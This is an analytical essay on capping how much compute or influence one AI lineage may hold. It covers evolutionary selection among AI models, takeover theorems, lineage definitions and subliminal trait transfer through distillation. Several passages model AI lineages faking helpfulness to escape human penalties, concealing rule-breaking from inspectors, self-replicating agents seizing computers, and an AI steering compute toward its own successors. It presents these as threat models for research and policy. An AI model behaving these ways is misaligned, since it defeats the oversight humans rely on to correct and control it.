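# Limits on the share of compute and influence held by any one AI lineage, alongside limits on copy numbers

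## Instance caps and share caps on AI lineages

An AI lineage is a model together with the models descended from it, such as the successive versions of a company's chatbot and the specialised variants that other firms have built on them. People disagree about where a lineage ends. Two kinds of rule could limit how far one lineage spreads. An instance cap limits how many copies of it, called instances, may run at once. A share cap limits the fraction it may hold of some total, such as all AI computation in a given period, all deployments, or the wealth and decision-making authority that AI systems hold.

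An instance cap and a share cap can have very different effects when instances use different amounts of compute (computing power, counted in operations or chip-hours). Suppose lineages A and B each run 100 instances, but B uses fifty times as much compute as A. B's model might be larger or reason for longer before each answer, or its owner might keep every copy busy while A's copies mostly sit idle. B then uses 50/51 of the pair's total compute, about 98 per cent. An instance cap of 100 would not affect either lineage, but a 60 per cent cap on share of compute would force B to cut its use from 50 units to 1.5 if A stayed at 1.

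The same gap opens for money and authority. One instance may run an investment fund while another of the same size answers homework questions.

### Why the difference matters: natural selection among AIs

The argument for looking beyond the number of copies comes from evolutionary theory. Selection is a change in how common a heritable trait is, because those that have it spread or decline. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for selection, which Hendrycks (2023) applies to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*: individuals differ in their traits (variation), later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones (heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention), and different variants propagate at different rates (differential fitness). None of these conditions requires genes, or even reproduction in the ordinary sense.

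AI development meets the conditions for natural selection fairly easily. Models vary because companies and armies adapt them to different jobs. Traits carry over because developers build new models by modifying old ones, and even when they train from scratch, they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments. Models also differ in fitness, since people copy, imitate and deploy some far more than others.

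Hendrycks then argues that this process will favour selfish traits, by which he means behaviour that helps a system propagate its own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. As an example, he compares an agent told "never break the law" with one told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things the first can't, so it will generally do better in a competitive market and more firms will adopt it. Firms that refuse to delegate decisions to such agents lose business to firms that do.

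This second step is much weaker than the first. Lewontin's conditions establish that selection will happen, but not how strong it will be or what it will favor. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that designers still lead the process, which makes it look more like domestication than competition in the wild. The article summarizes a 2026 paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who reply that openly released models, which anyone can modify and redeploy, make such competition plausible.

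*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a formal model in which selection favours some helpfulness. A lineage can spend part of its resources on serving humans, who may in return restore it after a failure that hits all its copies together. If humans offer no reward beyond restoration, the favoured share of helpful activity is at most p/c, where p is the chance of a shared failure in each training-and-deployment cycle and c is the fraction of resources that helping uses. With p at 2 per cent and c at 10 per cent, the limit is a fifth of the lineage's activity, even if humans never restore the wrong systems and the lineage can't restore itself. So selection need not produce pure selfishness, though on these numbers the model supports Hendrycks's worry more than it eases it.

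Both caps act on differential fitness and leave heredity unchanged. An instance cap stops a fitter lineage from gaining influence by running more copies. Once lineages A and B have both reached the cap, neither can outnumber the other. But B can still spend its extra earnings on bigger or busier copies, and its traits will then shape a growing share of all AI activity even though its number of copies stays the same.

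A share cap acts at a later stage. B can still earn more per unit of compute than A, but it can't use the surplus to raise its share above the cap. Below the cap, lineages gain and lose share as before, and B's variants still compete with one another within its allotment. A share cap may even preserve variation, since it leaves room for rivals that B would otherwise have displaced. Those rivals are a check on B, but the variation may also speed up adaptation. Hendrycks cites Fisher's theorem, under which the rate of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation.

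### Two meanings of "instance"

Whether an instance cap has this gap depends on what counts as an instance. In a November 2026 draft, Lo and Zhao define an AI instance as a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a chosen reference model. A larger deployed model counts as several instances, so population size measures compute rather than the number of deployed models. They define a lineage as the instances that share a heritable policy, such as those of one model family or one training recipe.

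Under that definition, an instance cap is already a compute cap. If one copy of A equals one quantum, then A has 100 instances and B has 5,000, and a cap of 100 would leave B with two running copies. This closes the loophole, but the cap is still an absolute limit rather than a share cap. With a ceiling of 5,000 quanta per lineage, B would comply and keep its 98 per cent share, because A uses only 100 quanta.

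Counting quanta measures compute well but is a poor guide to the number of separate agents. One copy of B occupies fifty quanta but makes one decision, whereas Lo and Zhao assume that the instances of a lineage choose their actions independently. That assumption suits copies that different customers run separately. They call it an approximation for cases like B, and treat the extreme case, in which a whole lineage acts as one, separately. The assumption also matters to their results, because the advantage of mixing helpful and self-serving behaviour depends on instances not all doing the same thing at once.

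The other natural reading is that an instance is any running copy, whatever its size. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) use a similar definition in *Ecology of AI Agents*. They count active AI systems rather than machines, processes or server calls, and they count a controller and its internal subagents as one unit when these act as one system. This is sensible for studying how populations grow, but as a legal definition it would let an operator attach a thousand subagents to one controller and report a single unit. Crawley and Tanaka avoid the problem by assuming that the mix of models, tools and resource budgets stays fixed as the population grows, which a regulator couldn't assume.

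In September 2026, OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents concurrently for a single project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A cap in the hundreds would therefore rule out work that laboratories now do. The project also shows that the number of agents is a poor measure of compute. OpenAI published results that improve with the compute used while the model works on a problem, but Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI doesn't explicitly state in its report whether the increase came from more compute per agent, more agents or both.

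### Who has proposed such caps

A brief search found no published proposal to cap the share of compute or influence that one AI lineage may hold, and little on capping the number of instances. Such a proposal may exist, but it has not become a recognised position with its own literature. There are scattered related ideas, most of which limit something else.

The nearest thing to an instance cap is what Crawley and Tanaka call population pacing. Their worry is that misaligned agents could break into computers and use them to deploy more agents, which could then break into more computers. In their model, N agents make a joint attempt in each round. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and success adds κ new agents per existing agent. Over the same round the population loses a fraction μ of its members to shutdowns, expired credentials and the like. With τ for the length of a round, the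 population changes according to

τ dN/dt = N [κ p(N) − μ]

and it grows when p(N) exceeds μ/κ. If agents work better together, p(N) rises with N, and there can be a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it takes off. In one of their worked cases 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, the break-even rate is 20 per cent, and collaboration helps only slightly. The critical size comes out at about 463. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see a shrinking population and might wrongly conclude that 500 were safe. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want laboratories to raise deployment numbers gradually, re-estimate the critical size for every new generation of models, and stay below it.

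This limit on numbers is meant to prevent a takeoff, and the model fixes the mix of agents, which rules out selection. The figures in the example are also illustrative, and the authors don't claim to know where the threshold lies for any real system.

In Crawley and Tanaka's model, success depends on the total useful work the population does, which rises with the number of agents, so a cap on that number alone is fragile. Suppose each agent got enough compute to do fifty times the work, with everything else unchanged. Crawley and Tanaka don't calculate this case, but the critical size would fall from 463 to about 9. A cap of 400 agents would be safe before the change and badly unsafe after it. Anyone who adopted population pacing would therefore have to hold compute per agent constant too, or recalculate the cap whenever that compute changed.

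*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes requiring operators to register every copy or subagent when an agent creates it, and an agent could not act through an unregistered one. It also caps the rate of escalation for a whole collection of agents as well as for each member, so that an agent can't get around its own limit by copying itself. The collective cap resembles a per-lineage limit because it stays the same however many copies share it. But a collection can include subagents with quite different functions, so it may not match a lineage, and the cap applies to escalation rather than to compute or a share of anything.

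Proposals to limit compute are more common, and they attach the limit to a system, a machine or an owner. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, recommends a global cap on the computing power used to train an AI system. This cap would not limit how many chips a developer uses to run the finished model. The website Keep the Future Human describes hardware controls that would also apply to running a model. Chips would connect only to an approved list of other chips, which limits the size of a cluster, and licences would let a user run a set amount of computation before needing new permission. The website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, in *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, advocates making it illegal for individuals to own more than a small number of unmonitored chips, for example eight of Nvidia's H100 processors. None of these rules limits the total compute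 a single lineage uses across all owners, so a thousand people with eight chips each could all run the same model.

Other proposals would control permission to replicate without limiting quantity. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives as one example a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the criteria of success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from open competition. The three want to stay in the breeder scenario. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, they demand central human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". The Brighter Side of News reports that they would also have people review where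 model components and merged models come from, which would address heredity, as neither kind of cap does. But a human authority could satisfy all of these rules by approving every copy of B, even while B took over the market.

Lo and Zhao model a penalty on replication, which is softer than a cap, but their result is also a warning for anyone designing a cap. In the model, humans judge each instance and reduce the number of offspring of those they judge self-serving. In their numerical example, the judges err 10 per cent of the time. Genuine helpfulness reduces a lineage's growth by 10 per cent, faking it by 15 per cent and escaping human control by 20 per cent. Genuine helpfulness is the best strategy only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Open selfishness does best under a weaker penalty, and faking does best under a harsher one because humans sometimes penalise honest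 systems by mistake but never penalise successful fakers.

Hendrycks comes closest to setting a threshold on shares when he describes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and humans that would band together against any agent that tried to seize power. He writes that such a coalition works only as long as no single agent is stronger than all the rest combined, which amounts to a ceiling of one half on any agent's share of total power. He notes that power often concentrates well past what such a coalition could handle, but he doesn't turn the condition into a rule. He concludes by recommending research on AI safety, withholding rights from AIs for the next several decades, and international cooperation to reduce competitive pressure.

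## How selection continues when the number of copies is fixed

A lineage can gain ground without making a single new copy, so long as it turns its resources into further resources faster than its rivals do. The replicator equation, a standard description of selection, follows from this by bookkeeping. Suppose a lineage holds R units of some resource, say compute, and each unit becomes g units after one period of earning and reinvestment. The number g is the lineage's growth factor. After one period the lineage holds gR units. Dividing that by what all the lineages together then hold gives

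new share = old share × growth factor ÷ average growth factor

where the average weights each lineage by its old share. A lineage with a below-average growth factor loses share even if it is still growing.

The number of copies doesn't appear in this equation, but a lineage's resources equal its number of copies times its resources per copy. Its growth factor is therefore the growth factor for copies times the growth factor for resources per copy. A binding instance cap holds the growth factor for copies at 1 but doesn't limit growth in resources per copy.

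An owner limited to 100 copies can run larger models or let each copy compute for longer, as lineage B's owner could. The owner can also buy faster hardware so that the copies finish more jobs in a day. Tools such as databases, laboratory equipment or the ability to place orders let each copy do more with its output. Influence can also grow with hardly any extra compute. A copy that manages a billion dollars may do much the same calculations as one that manages ten million, and a copy gains authority when people stop reviewing its decisions.

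In an invented example, two lineages, C and D, each start with 100 instances and half of all compute. C's compute grows by 10 per cent a quarter and D's by 5 per cent. After one quarter C's share is 0.5 × 1.10 ÷ 1.075, or about 51.2 per cent. After t quarters the ratio of C's compute to D's is (1.10/1.05)^t, and C passes 90 per cent of the total after 48 quarters, or twelve years. Both lineages still have 100 instances, but each of C's uses about 97 times as much compute as it did at the start. Each of D's uses about 10 times as much, yet D's share of the total has fallen below 10 per cent.

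The speed at which C's share grows depends on the ratio of the two growth factors. With factors of 1.50 and 1.25, a ratio of 1.2, C would pass 90 per cent after 13 quarters. With a ratio of 1.01, this would take 55 years.

This example assumes that extra compute earns at the same rate however much a copy already has, which may well be false. If a copy's earnings instead rise with the square root of its compute, four times the compute only doubles the earnings. In that case, if C and D start with the same returns as before, C's share is about 70 per cent after 48 quarters and levels off at 80 per cent. An instance cap can therefore weaken selection if it forces growth into uses whose returns diminish faster than the returns from adding copies. How much it weakens selection depends on the task. Returns presumably diminish quickly when a copy thinks longer about a routine customer query, but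 they may not when it holds more money or authority.

### Harris's model of AIs that design their successors

C and D keep the same growth factors for twelve years, which real lineages won't do, since each new version differs from the last. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models lineages in which every generation can be different. Each AI is a program that proposes successors with certain probabilities. Humans don't control those probabilities, but they do control how much compute a program's descendants receive, an amount Harris calls the program's fitness. Because the model never returns to an earlier program, the possible histories form an endlessly branching tree.

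Suppose a program in the model holds 10 units of compute, has a fitness of 1.2, and proposes successor X with probability 0.75 and successor Y with probability 0.25. Its successors then receive 12 units, 9 for X and 3 for Y. In each generation, the total compute held by a lineage (a program and all its descendants) is multiplied by the average fitness of its current programs.

Harris measures a lineage's long-run success by starting it with one unit and taking the s-th root of its total after s generations. If the result converges as s grows, the limit is the lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean, over generations, of the lineage's average fitness. If the result keeps oscillating, Harris uses the upper and lower bounds of the oscillation instead.

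The takeover theorem applies when all programs are divided into two groups, S and T. If the lower exponent of S is greater than the upper exponent of T, then S's share tends to 1 and T's to 0. To prove this, we choose two numbers a and b between the exponents, with a smaller than b. Eventually T's total is at most a^t and S's total is at least b^t, so T's share is at most 1/(1 + (b/a)^t), which tends to 0. With a = 1.05 and b = 1.10, this bound equals D's share in the example above.

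Harris doesn't discuss limits on copy numbers, but the proof doesn't depend on whether a lineage's compute runs one enormous program or a million small ones. The theorem therefore also holds when the number of copies is capped, provided humans can still vary how much compute each program's descendants get.

In the model, unlike in the two-lineage example, the lineage that performs best today need not win in the end. Suppose one lineage has a fitness of 1.00 for ten generations and 1.10 after that, and it competes from an equal start against a lineage that stays at 1.05. The first lineage falls to 38 per cent of the total, draws level around generation 21, and then takes over. Anyone who chose which lineage to watch from the first ten generations would have chosen the wrong one. Harris also shows that a descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because whatever the descendant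 achieves also counts towards the ancestor's lineage. When all the exponents exist, every branch whose exponent is below that of the original program eventually loses its share, however well it does for a while.

A lineage can take over a population without average fitness rising. Harris uses the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between parents and offspring. For average fitness, the selection part equals the variance in fitness divided by the average. For C and D at the start this is 0.000625 ÷ 1.075, so selection raises the average growth factor by about 0.0006 a quarter. If new versions were typically worse than their parents by more than that, the average would fall while C kept gaining share. In Harris's model, fitness can decline towards zero if each program designs a worse successor.

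To rule this out, Harris adds two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which can then produce only further copies of itself. Under these conditions, average fitness converges to the highest value that any reachable program can approach. This may not be good for humans, because fitness here is only the amount of compute they hand out.

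The simplifications are considerable, and Harris lists most of them. In the model, lineages don't communicate, form coalitions or react to one another, and programs don't adapt to what humans do. The tree excludes merging two AI models or reusing parts of old ones, both of which developers do. The theorem also describes only what happens as time goes to infinity. A lineage growing at 1.051 a quarter will take over from one growing at 1.05, but from an equal start it takes about 577 years to reach 90 per cent, so a takeover theorem alone is no reason for alarm.

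### Fitness without offspring

Lineages with a fixed number of copies can still differ in fitness if fitness is measured by something other than the number of offspring, which is biologists' usual measure. Some biologists and philosophers have rejected that measure. In *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy* (1980), Leigh Van Valen argued that fitness is roughly control over energy, in particular the energy available for growth and reproduction. He objected to counting individuals because they differ in size and quality, and because in many organisms it is arbitrary where one individual ends and the next begins. His objection applies equally well to counting instances of an AI.

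Van Valen identified a component of fitness that he called expansion, a change in the size of an evolving unit while it persists. His example was human blood groups. If the trends of the time continued, the frequency of the gene variants for group A would fall from 0.215 to 0.205 in about 35 years. This rapid change was due only to some populations growing faster than others. No population died out or split, and the blood groups themselves did not cause the change. Because the people in those populations had children, the example shows selection among a fixed number of populations rather than a fixed number of people.

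The quaking aspen, which can spread by sending up new trunks from its own roots, is a closer parallel. Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, recounts how the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard used this example. What looks like a forest may be one organism that has crowded out its competitors by growing and surviving instead of multiplying. The largest covers perhaps 100 acres. Bouchard (2008), in *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages*, therefore proposed that biologists could assess fitness by how well lineages persist, with reproduction as just one way to persist.

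Papale thinks persistence alone explains too little. It can explain how a trait becomes common, since some things disappear sooner than others, but not where complex new traits come from, because the population will probably die out before useful changes can accumulate. In Papale's own account, the population must regenerate to some extent before selection can build adaptations, but this doesn't require parents producing offspring. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the importance of lineage-forming reproduction in evolution by natural selection*, reply that none of the cases cited by Papale and a like-minded author shows full-blown natural selection without parents and offspring.

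Selection can continue under an instance cap on any of these accounts, because an owner can still replace an old version with a new one. A lineage limited to 100 instances could go through fifty generations of models, each derived from the last. Since these models vary, inherit traits and replace one another, even those who think selection requires reproduction should expect new traits to build up. Only a rule that also prohibited changes to the models would limit selection to differences in how long they persist, and it would block useful upgrades too.

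Van Valen assumed that the energy available to living things was roughly constant, so whatever one species gained, others lost. But the total supply of compute grows. Shares of it still add up to 100 per cent, but a lineage can lose share while its owner gets richer every year, and that owner has less reason to object than if the supply were fixed.

### A fixed set of investors

Economists have studied selection among a fixed set of investors who gain or lose wealth. Lawrence Blume and David Easley's *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992) models investors who repeatedly divide their wealth among assets that pay off in different circumstances. If all of them save the same fraction of their wealth, each investor's new share of total wealth equals the old share times the return on that investor's portfolio, divided by the average return. This is the replicator equation again, with wealth in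 place of compute and growth factors that depend partly on luck.

A betting pool with two investors shows how selection can continue while the number of competitors stays fixed. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and those who bet on the correct side split the pool in proportion to their stakes. One investor always puts 60 per cent of her wealth on heads and 40 per cent on tails, while the other splits his evenly. If they start with equal wealth, she will typically need about 110 rounds to hold 90 per cent of the total, though luck can make the wait much shorter or longer.

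Blume and Easley found that, with equal saving rates, the investor who does best in the long run is the one who maximises the expected logarithm of growth. Perfectly rational investors can therefore lose nearly everything if they want something other than long-run growth. Like Harris's lineage exponent, this criterion favours a high geometric mean, which volatility lowers. If a lineage's quarterly growth factor alternates between 1.5 and 0.7, the arithmetic mean is 1.10, but the lineage grows by only 5 per cent over two quarters, so it loses to one that grows by 5 per cent every quarter.

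Their later paper, *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), models investors who choose how much to consume and how much to save. When markets are complete (people can trade every risk), long-run survival depends on investors' patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, but not on their attitudes to risk. If markets are incomplete, investors with accurate beliefs can lose out to investors with less accurate ones.

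Patience matters for AI lineages because a lineage's growth factor depends on how much it reinvests as well as how much it earns. Suppose D earns 25 per cent a quarter on its compute and its owner pays out four-fifths of that to shareholders or charity, while C earns 20 per cent and reinvests half. Their growth factors are then 1.05 for D and 1.10 for C, as in the original example, and C takes 90 per cent of compute even though it is less profitable. Selection here favours reinvestment, and a customer choosing between them might reasonably prefer D.

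Studies of real firms suggest that selection may be slow. *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth* (Dosi, Moschella, Pugliese and Tamagni, 2015) covers manufacturers in the United States, France, Germany and Britain. Their productivity rose mainly because firms improved internally, and much less because productive firms took market share from unproductive ones. A firm's productivity relative to its competitors explained little of its growth, and recent improvements in productivity explained somewhat more. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) found that among American plants making simple goods such as concrete and sugar, demand for a plant's output affected its survival more than its technical efficiency did.

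These findings are consistent with the replicator equation, which is arithmetic, but they show that being good at something is only loosely connected to a high growth factor. Customers stay with familiar suppliers, lenders misjudge firms, and managers decline to expand. Competitors also copy what works. If D's owner needed one year to copy C's advantage, C's share would rise from 50 to about 55 per cent and then stop.

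Selection could be stronger in AI than in the concrete industry, since software customers can sometimes change supplier in an afternoon and a better model can serve many markets at once, or weaker, because competitors copy one another's methods so quickly. The studies of manufacturing don't show which is true, but they do suggest that twelve years of uninterrupted advantage would be an extreme case.

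### Does human control turn selection into domestication?

Even if one lineage does gain on the others, it may not be dangerous. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich base their comparison with domestication on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which processes can be more or less Darwinian. In the most clearly Darwinian processes, small variations arise without foresight, pass from parents to offspring, and spread or vanish without anyone choosing. AI developers, by contrast, make large deliberate changes, borrow ideas from competitors' models, and decide which systems to release. The borrowing mixes the lines of descent, which Boudry and Friederich think weakens natural selection.

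Boudry and Friederich give most weight to humans doing the choosing. Dogs satisfy Lewontin's conditions too, and breeders have made many of them meek by killing aggressive animals or refusing to breed from them. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction and feral when it escapes that control. AI systems were still domesticated when they wrote, since GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by competing in the wild. They add that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, because an army could breed AIs to be lethal, just as people have bred fighting dogs.

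*The Selfish Machine* uses the history of aviation and nuclear power to argue that market competition need not override what designers want. Both industries became safer under competition, because passengers cared about crashes, regulators set standards, and courts made careless firms pay. In a popular essay with the same title, Boudry (2025) extends the argument to rival states, which want powerful AIs but not ones that turn on their makers. He adds that companies rush to fix chatbots that encourage suicide, and that some models became so cautious that users complained of boredom.

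This is a good objection to the claim that selection must produce selfish AIs, but not to the claim that selection will concentrate resources, because the replicator equation works the same way whoever does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the total weight of mammals. Cattle account for part of that because they are useful to people. A docile, popular and well-regulated AI lineage could come to hold 90 per cent of compute in the same way.

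Defining domestication as human control over reproduction also has the problem that Van Valen found with counting offspring. For AI, reproduction means copying, so an effective instance cap would give humans complete control over it. Every lineage would then count as domesticated, even if its 100 copies were accumulating money and authority that nobody had decided to give them. For AI, the better test is who decides which lineages get more resources, and how much that person can see.

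Suppose that breaking rules raises a lineage's growth factor from 1.05 to 1.10, and that inspectors find and shut down some fraction of the rule-breakers' resources each quarter. Rule-breakers then grow more slowly than compliant lineages only if that fraction exceeds about 4.5 per cent. Dog breeders easily exceed this sort of threshold because bites are easy to notice. Boudry and Friederich argue that people bred crops and animals successfully without understanding genes, so the opacity of AI systems needn't make selection blind. Their argument holds where the harmful behaviour is visible, but it helps less with an agent that conceals a price-fixing arrangement or harms people who aren't its customers. Aviation is a rather favourable precedent because a plane crash hurts both the airline and its passengers.

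Boudry and Friederich also suspect that the argument from deception is circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness from the selectors must already be selfish. But if some variants happen to do profitable things that reviewers don't notice, and their owners give them more resources because of the profits, selection can favor concealment even when no AI was scheming at the start. Boudry and Friederich are right that this would have to continue over many generations without designers noticing. Companies respond quickly to public scandals, which is some evidence that designers would often notice.

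Boudry and Friederich's domestication argument is strongest where an AI earns money and humans decide how to spend the money. If a company's directors review each system every year and set its compute budget, they act as breeders and can refuse more compute to a profitable system that worries them. The argument is weaker if the company has software move budget each week towards whichever model earned the highest return. Humans still chose the criterion, but a model can now gain budget through anything that raises its measured return, including things the directors would have rejected had they looked.

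An agent that keeps its earnings and buys its own compute might be unable to copy itself, and so count as domesticated, yet compete for resources much as a feral system would. Boudry and Friederich name computing time and money among the things that feral AIs would compete for, but the AIs in their scenario also copy themselves, whereas this agent needs only its earnings to compete. Customers could still restrain it by refusing to pay, as in Boudry's argument from consumer preference, but that restraint would weaken if many of them were AI agents with their own purchasing criteria.

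The objection is hardest to sustain when an AI allocates compute among candidate successors. Harris describes AIs as already having a substantial and growing part in designing the next generation, but his model leaves the allocation of compute to humans. If developers delegated that as well, AIs would both propose the successors and decide how fast each one grew. Boudry and Friederich reply that intelligent AIs would direct their own evolution with foresight, so the process would be no blinder than human breeding. But dogs became gentle because their breeders wanted gentle dogs, and an AI breeder's foresight would help humans only if the AI wanted what they want. An AI that preferred successors resembling itself could deliberately raise its own lineage's growth factor without adding to the number of copies in use.

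## What counts as one lineage

A share cap applies to all of a lineage's models combined, so someone has to decide which models belong to the lineage. This is easy in Harris's model, where every program has exactly one parent. Ancestry is less clear for real models. Developers may fine-tune an existing model (train it further, usually on a smaller set of data), distil it (train another model on its outputs) or merge it with a second model by combining their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They may also train a new model from scratch with the same methods as the last one.

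Suppose that six invented models use all of the world's AI compute in some period.

| Model | Where it comes from | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| A | Its developer trained it from scratch | 20% |
| A1 | A's developer fine-tuned A | 10% |
| B | A second firm fine-tuned A | 10% |
| C | A third firm distilled A | 15% |
| D | A fourth firm merged A with E | 10% |
| E | A fifth firm trained it from scratch | 35% |

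If the law caps each lineage at 40 per cent, A's lineage may or may not comply.

| What joins a model to A | Models counted | A's lineage | Over the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common developer | A, A1 | 30% | No |
| Descent of weights | A, A1, B, D | 50% | Yes |
| Weights or distillation | A, A1, B, C, D | 65% | Yes |
| Weights or distillation, with D split between its parents | A, A1, B, C, half of D | 60% | Yes |

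Depending on how a lineage is defined, A's developer could be ten points under the cap or 25 points over it with the same models. Under the widest definition, it might be unable to comply. Even if it shut down A and A1, B, C and D, which other firms run, would hold 35 of the remaining 70 units of compute, or 50 per cent, which is still over the cap.

### What models inherit

Selection acts on heritable traits, so a definition is useful here if it groups models that share traits because one got them from another.

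Inheriting weights is the closest thing in AI to biological descent. Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights and adjusts them, so the child keeps whatever the new training doesn't change, including tendencies nobody has noticed. If the parent's answers subtly favour its maker's products, the child's may well do the same.

Distillation trains the student to reproduce the teacher's behaviour without copying its weights. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out that the student can inherit the teacher's persistent errors even when data is abundant. Corrections seem to transfer less reliably. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods for stopping models from relying on misleading shortcuts in their data, across five model sizes and four datasets. Ordinary distillation didn't reliably pass the correction on, and students often relied on the shortcuts more than their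 teachers did. C might therefore copy A's faults and miss some of the corrections.

Lo and Zhao allow models to count as one lineage if they share a training recipe, meaning the same architecture, data and training methods. This groups related models that a rule based on shared weights would miss. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, give the example of two versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 model, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, lists each as a base model, so they count as founders of separate families. But recipes also spread through published papers and staff who change jobs, so a loose definition of a shared recipe would put most of the industry in one lineage. Under a strict definition, a developer could leave its lineage by changing a dataset.

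A lineage can be defined as all the systems from one developer, since they share its budgets, commercial incentives and company policy. This is the easiest definition to check, and it suits a cap meant to limit the power of the people who own AI systems. But such a cap does little to stop a trait from spreading. If A's developer released A's weights to everyone, A's habits could take over the market through other firms' versions while the developer's own share stayed at 30 per cent.

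Shared dispositions are the most direct target, because a disposition is the trait itself. If C and E both hide their mistakes from users, a rule based on dispositions could count them together regardless of ancestry. But every model has many dispositions. If a regulator grouped models by honesty, all the honest ones would form one lineage, and a 40 per cent cap would require dishonest models to hold at least 60 per cent of compute. The regulator could apply the rule only to harmful dispositions, but then it might as well forbid those dispositions.

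### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues have the best data on how models descend from one another. They collected the metadata of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where people who upload a derived model can record which model they started from. The families range from small trees to sprawling networks, with some lines nearly 40 generations deep. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives over five generations, but only two of the eighteen models derived directly from it had derivatives of their own.

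Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the terms in two models' metadata, which covers details such as licence, language and task, and giving more weight to rare terms. Members of a family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. But fine-tuned siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which wouldn't happen if each child copied the parent with random errors. Traits also changed quickly and in consistent directions. Licences differed across 15 per cent of 320,065 parent-child links, and 84 per cent of those changes followed a single ordering, broadly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. The recorded task changed across 23 per cent of links.

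Related models are more alike than unrelated ones, which is heredity in Lewontin's sense. This is weak evidence about behaviour, because a model's licence is just what a person entered in a form. Some of the likeness between siblings may also come from record-keeping, since fine-tuned siblings carry a tag naming their common parent, which the parent has no reason to carry, and about 30 per cent of derivative models have documentation that mentions automatic generation. The family trees also depend on people declaring the parent model, and detecting undeclared descent is a separate problem.

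### Do distilled models inherit hidden traits?

C's developer presumably distilled A to make C behave like A, which is already a good reason to count C in A's lineage. C may also pick up traits that appear nowhere in the outputs it trained on, an effect Alex Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment and repeats it. A teacher model is instructed to love a particular animal, such as cats. It then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any reply containing anything except numbers and separators. A student model trains on 10,000 of these lists without seeing the instruction. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

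Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in an open model from the Qwen family, but not between models that started from different random weights. They also gave a mathematical reason for this. Under certain conditions, when student and teacher start from the same weights, training the student to match the teacher's outputs makes it more like the teacher in general. If this explanation were complete, hidden traits would pass only between models descended from the same starting weights, and filtering might be enough to keep them out of an unrelated student.

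Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even between copies of one model. They fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them. The transfer was strongest when the addition was of intermediate size, with the best size varying by animal, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of the conversation. One Qwen student trained with its default instructions mentioned wolves in about 50 per cent of answers when given those instructions and about 13 per cent when given none, compared with 9 per cent before training.

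Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, transferred preferences between models with different starting weights, data, sizes and architectures. They trained many student models on lists of numbers generated by teacher models with a favourite animal. They counted a run as successful if the student's preference for that animal was stronger than every control student's. The table gives the share of successful runs and, for those runs, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal.

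| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The last row represents 774 successful runs, and chance would produce more than 229 only about one time in twenty, so the result is stronger than it looks. Tang and colleagues also found transfer in a small model after training all its weights, so it is too strong to call transfer a LoRA artifact in general. However, their models were mostly tiny, and some of the largest effects between different Pythia models came after training that damaged the student's language ability.

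The preference passed more easily between unrelated models with a second method, in which the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next token (a word or piece of one). It passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs built on the same model had no consistent advantage. A firm that copies a rival's closed chatbot would usually see only the text, so the experiments with number lists are the closer comparison. The result also depended on which model was the teacher. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion but acquired little from any of them.

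C's developer therefore probably can't rely on filtering to break the link with A. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn in the same proportions, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect. But these experiments covered preferences for animals, trees and colours, so they don't establish that a tendency to deceive or to seek resources would pass as easily.

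### Where a lineage begins

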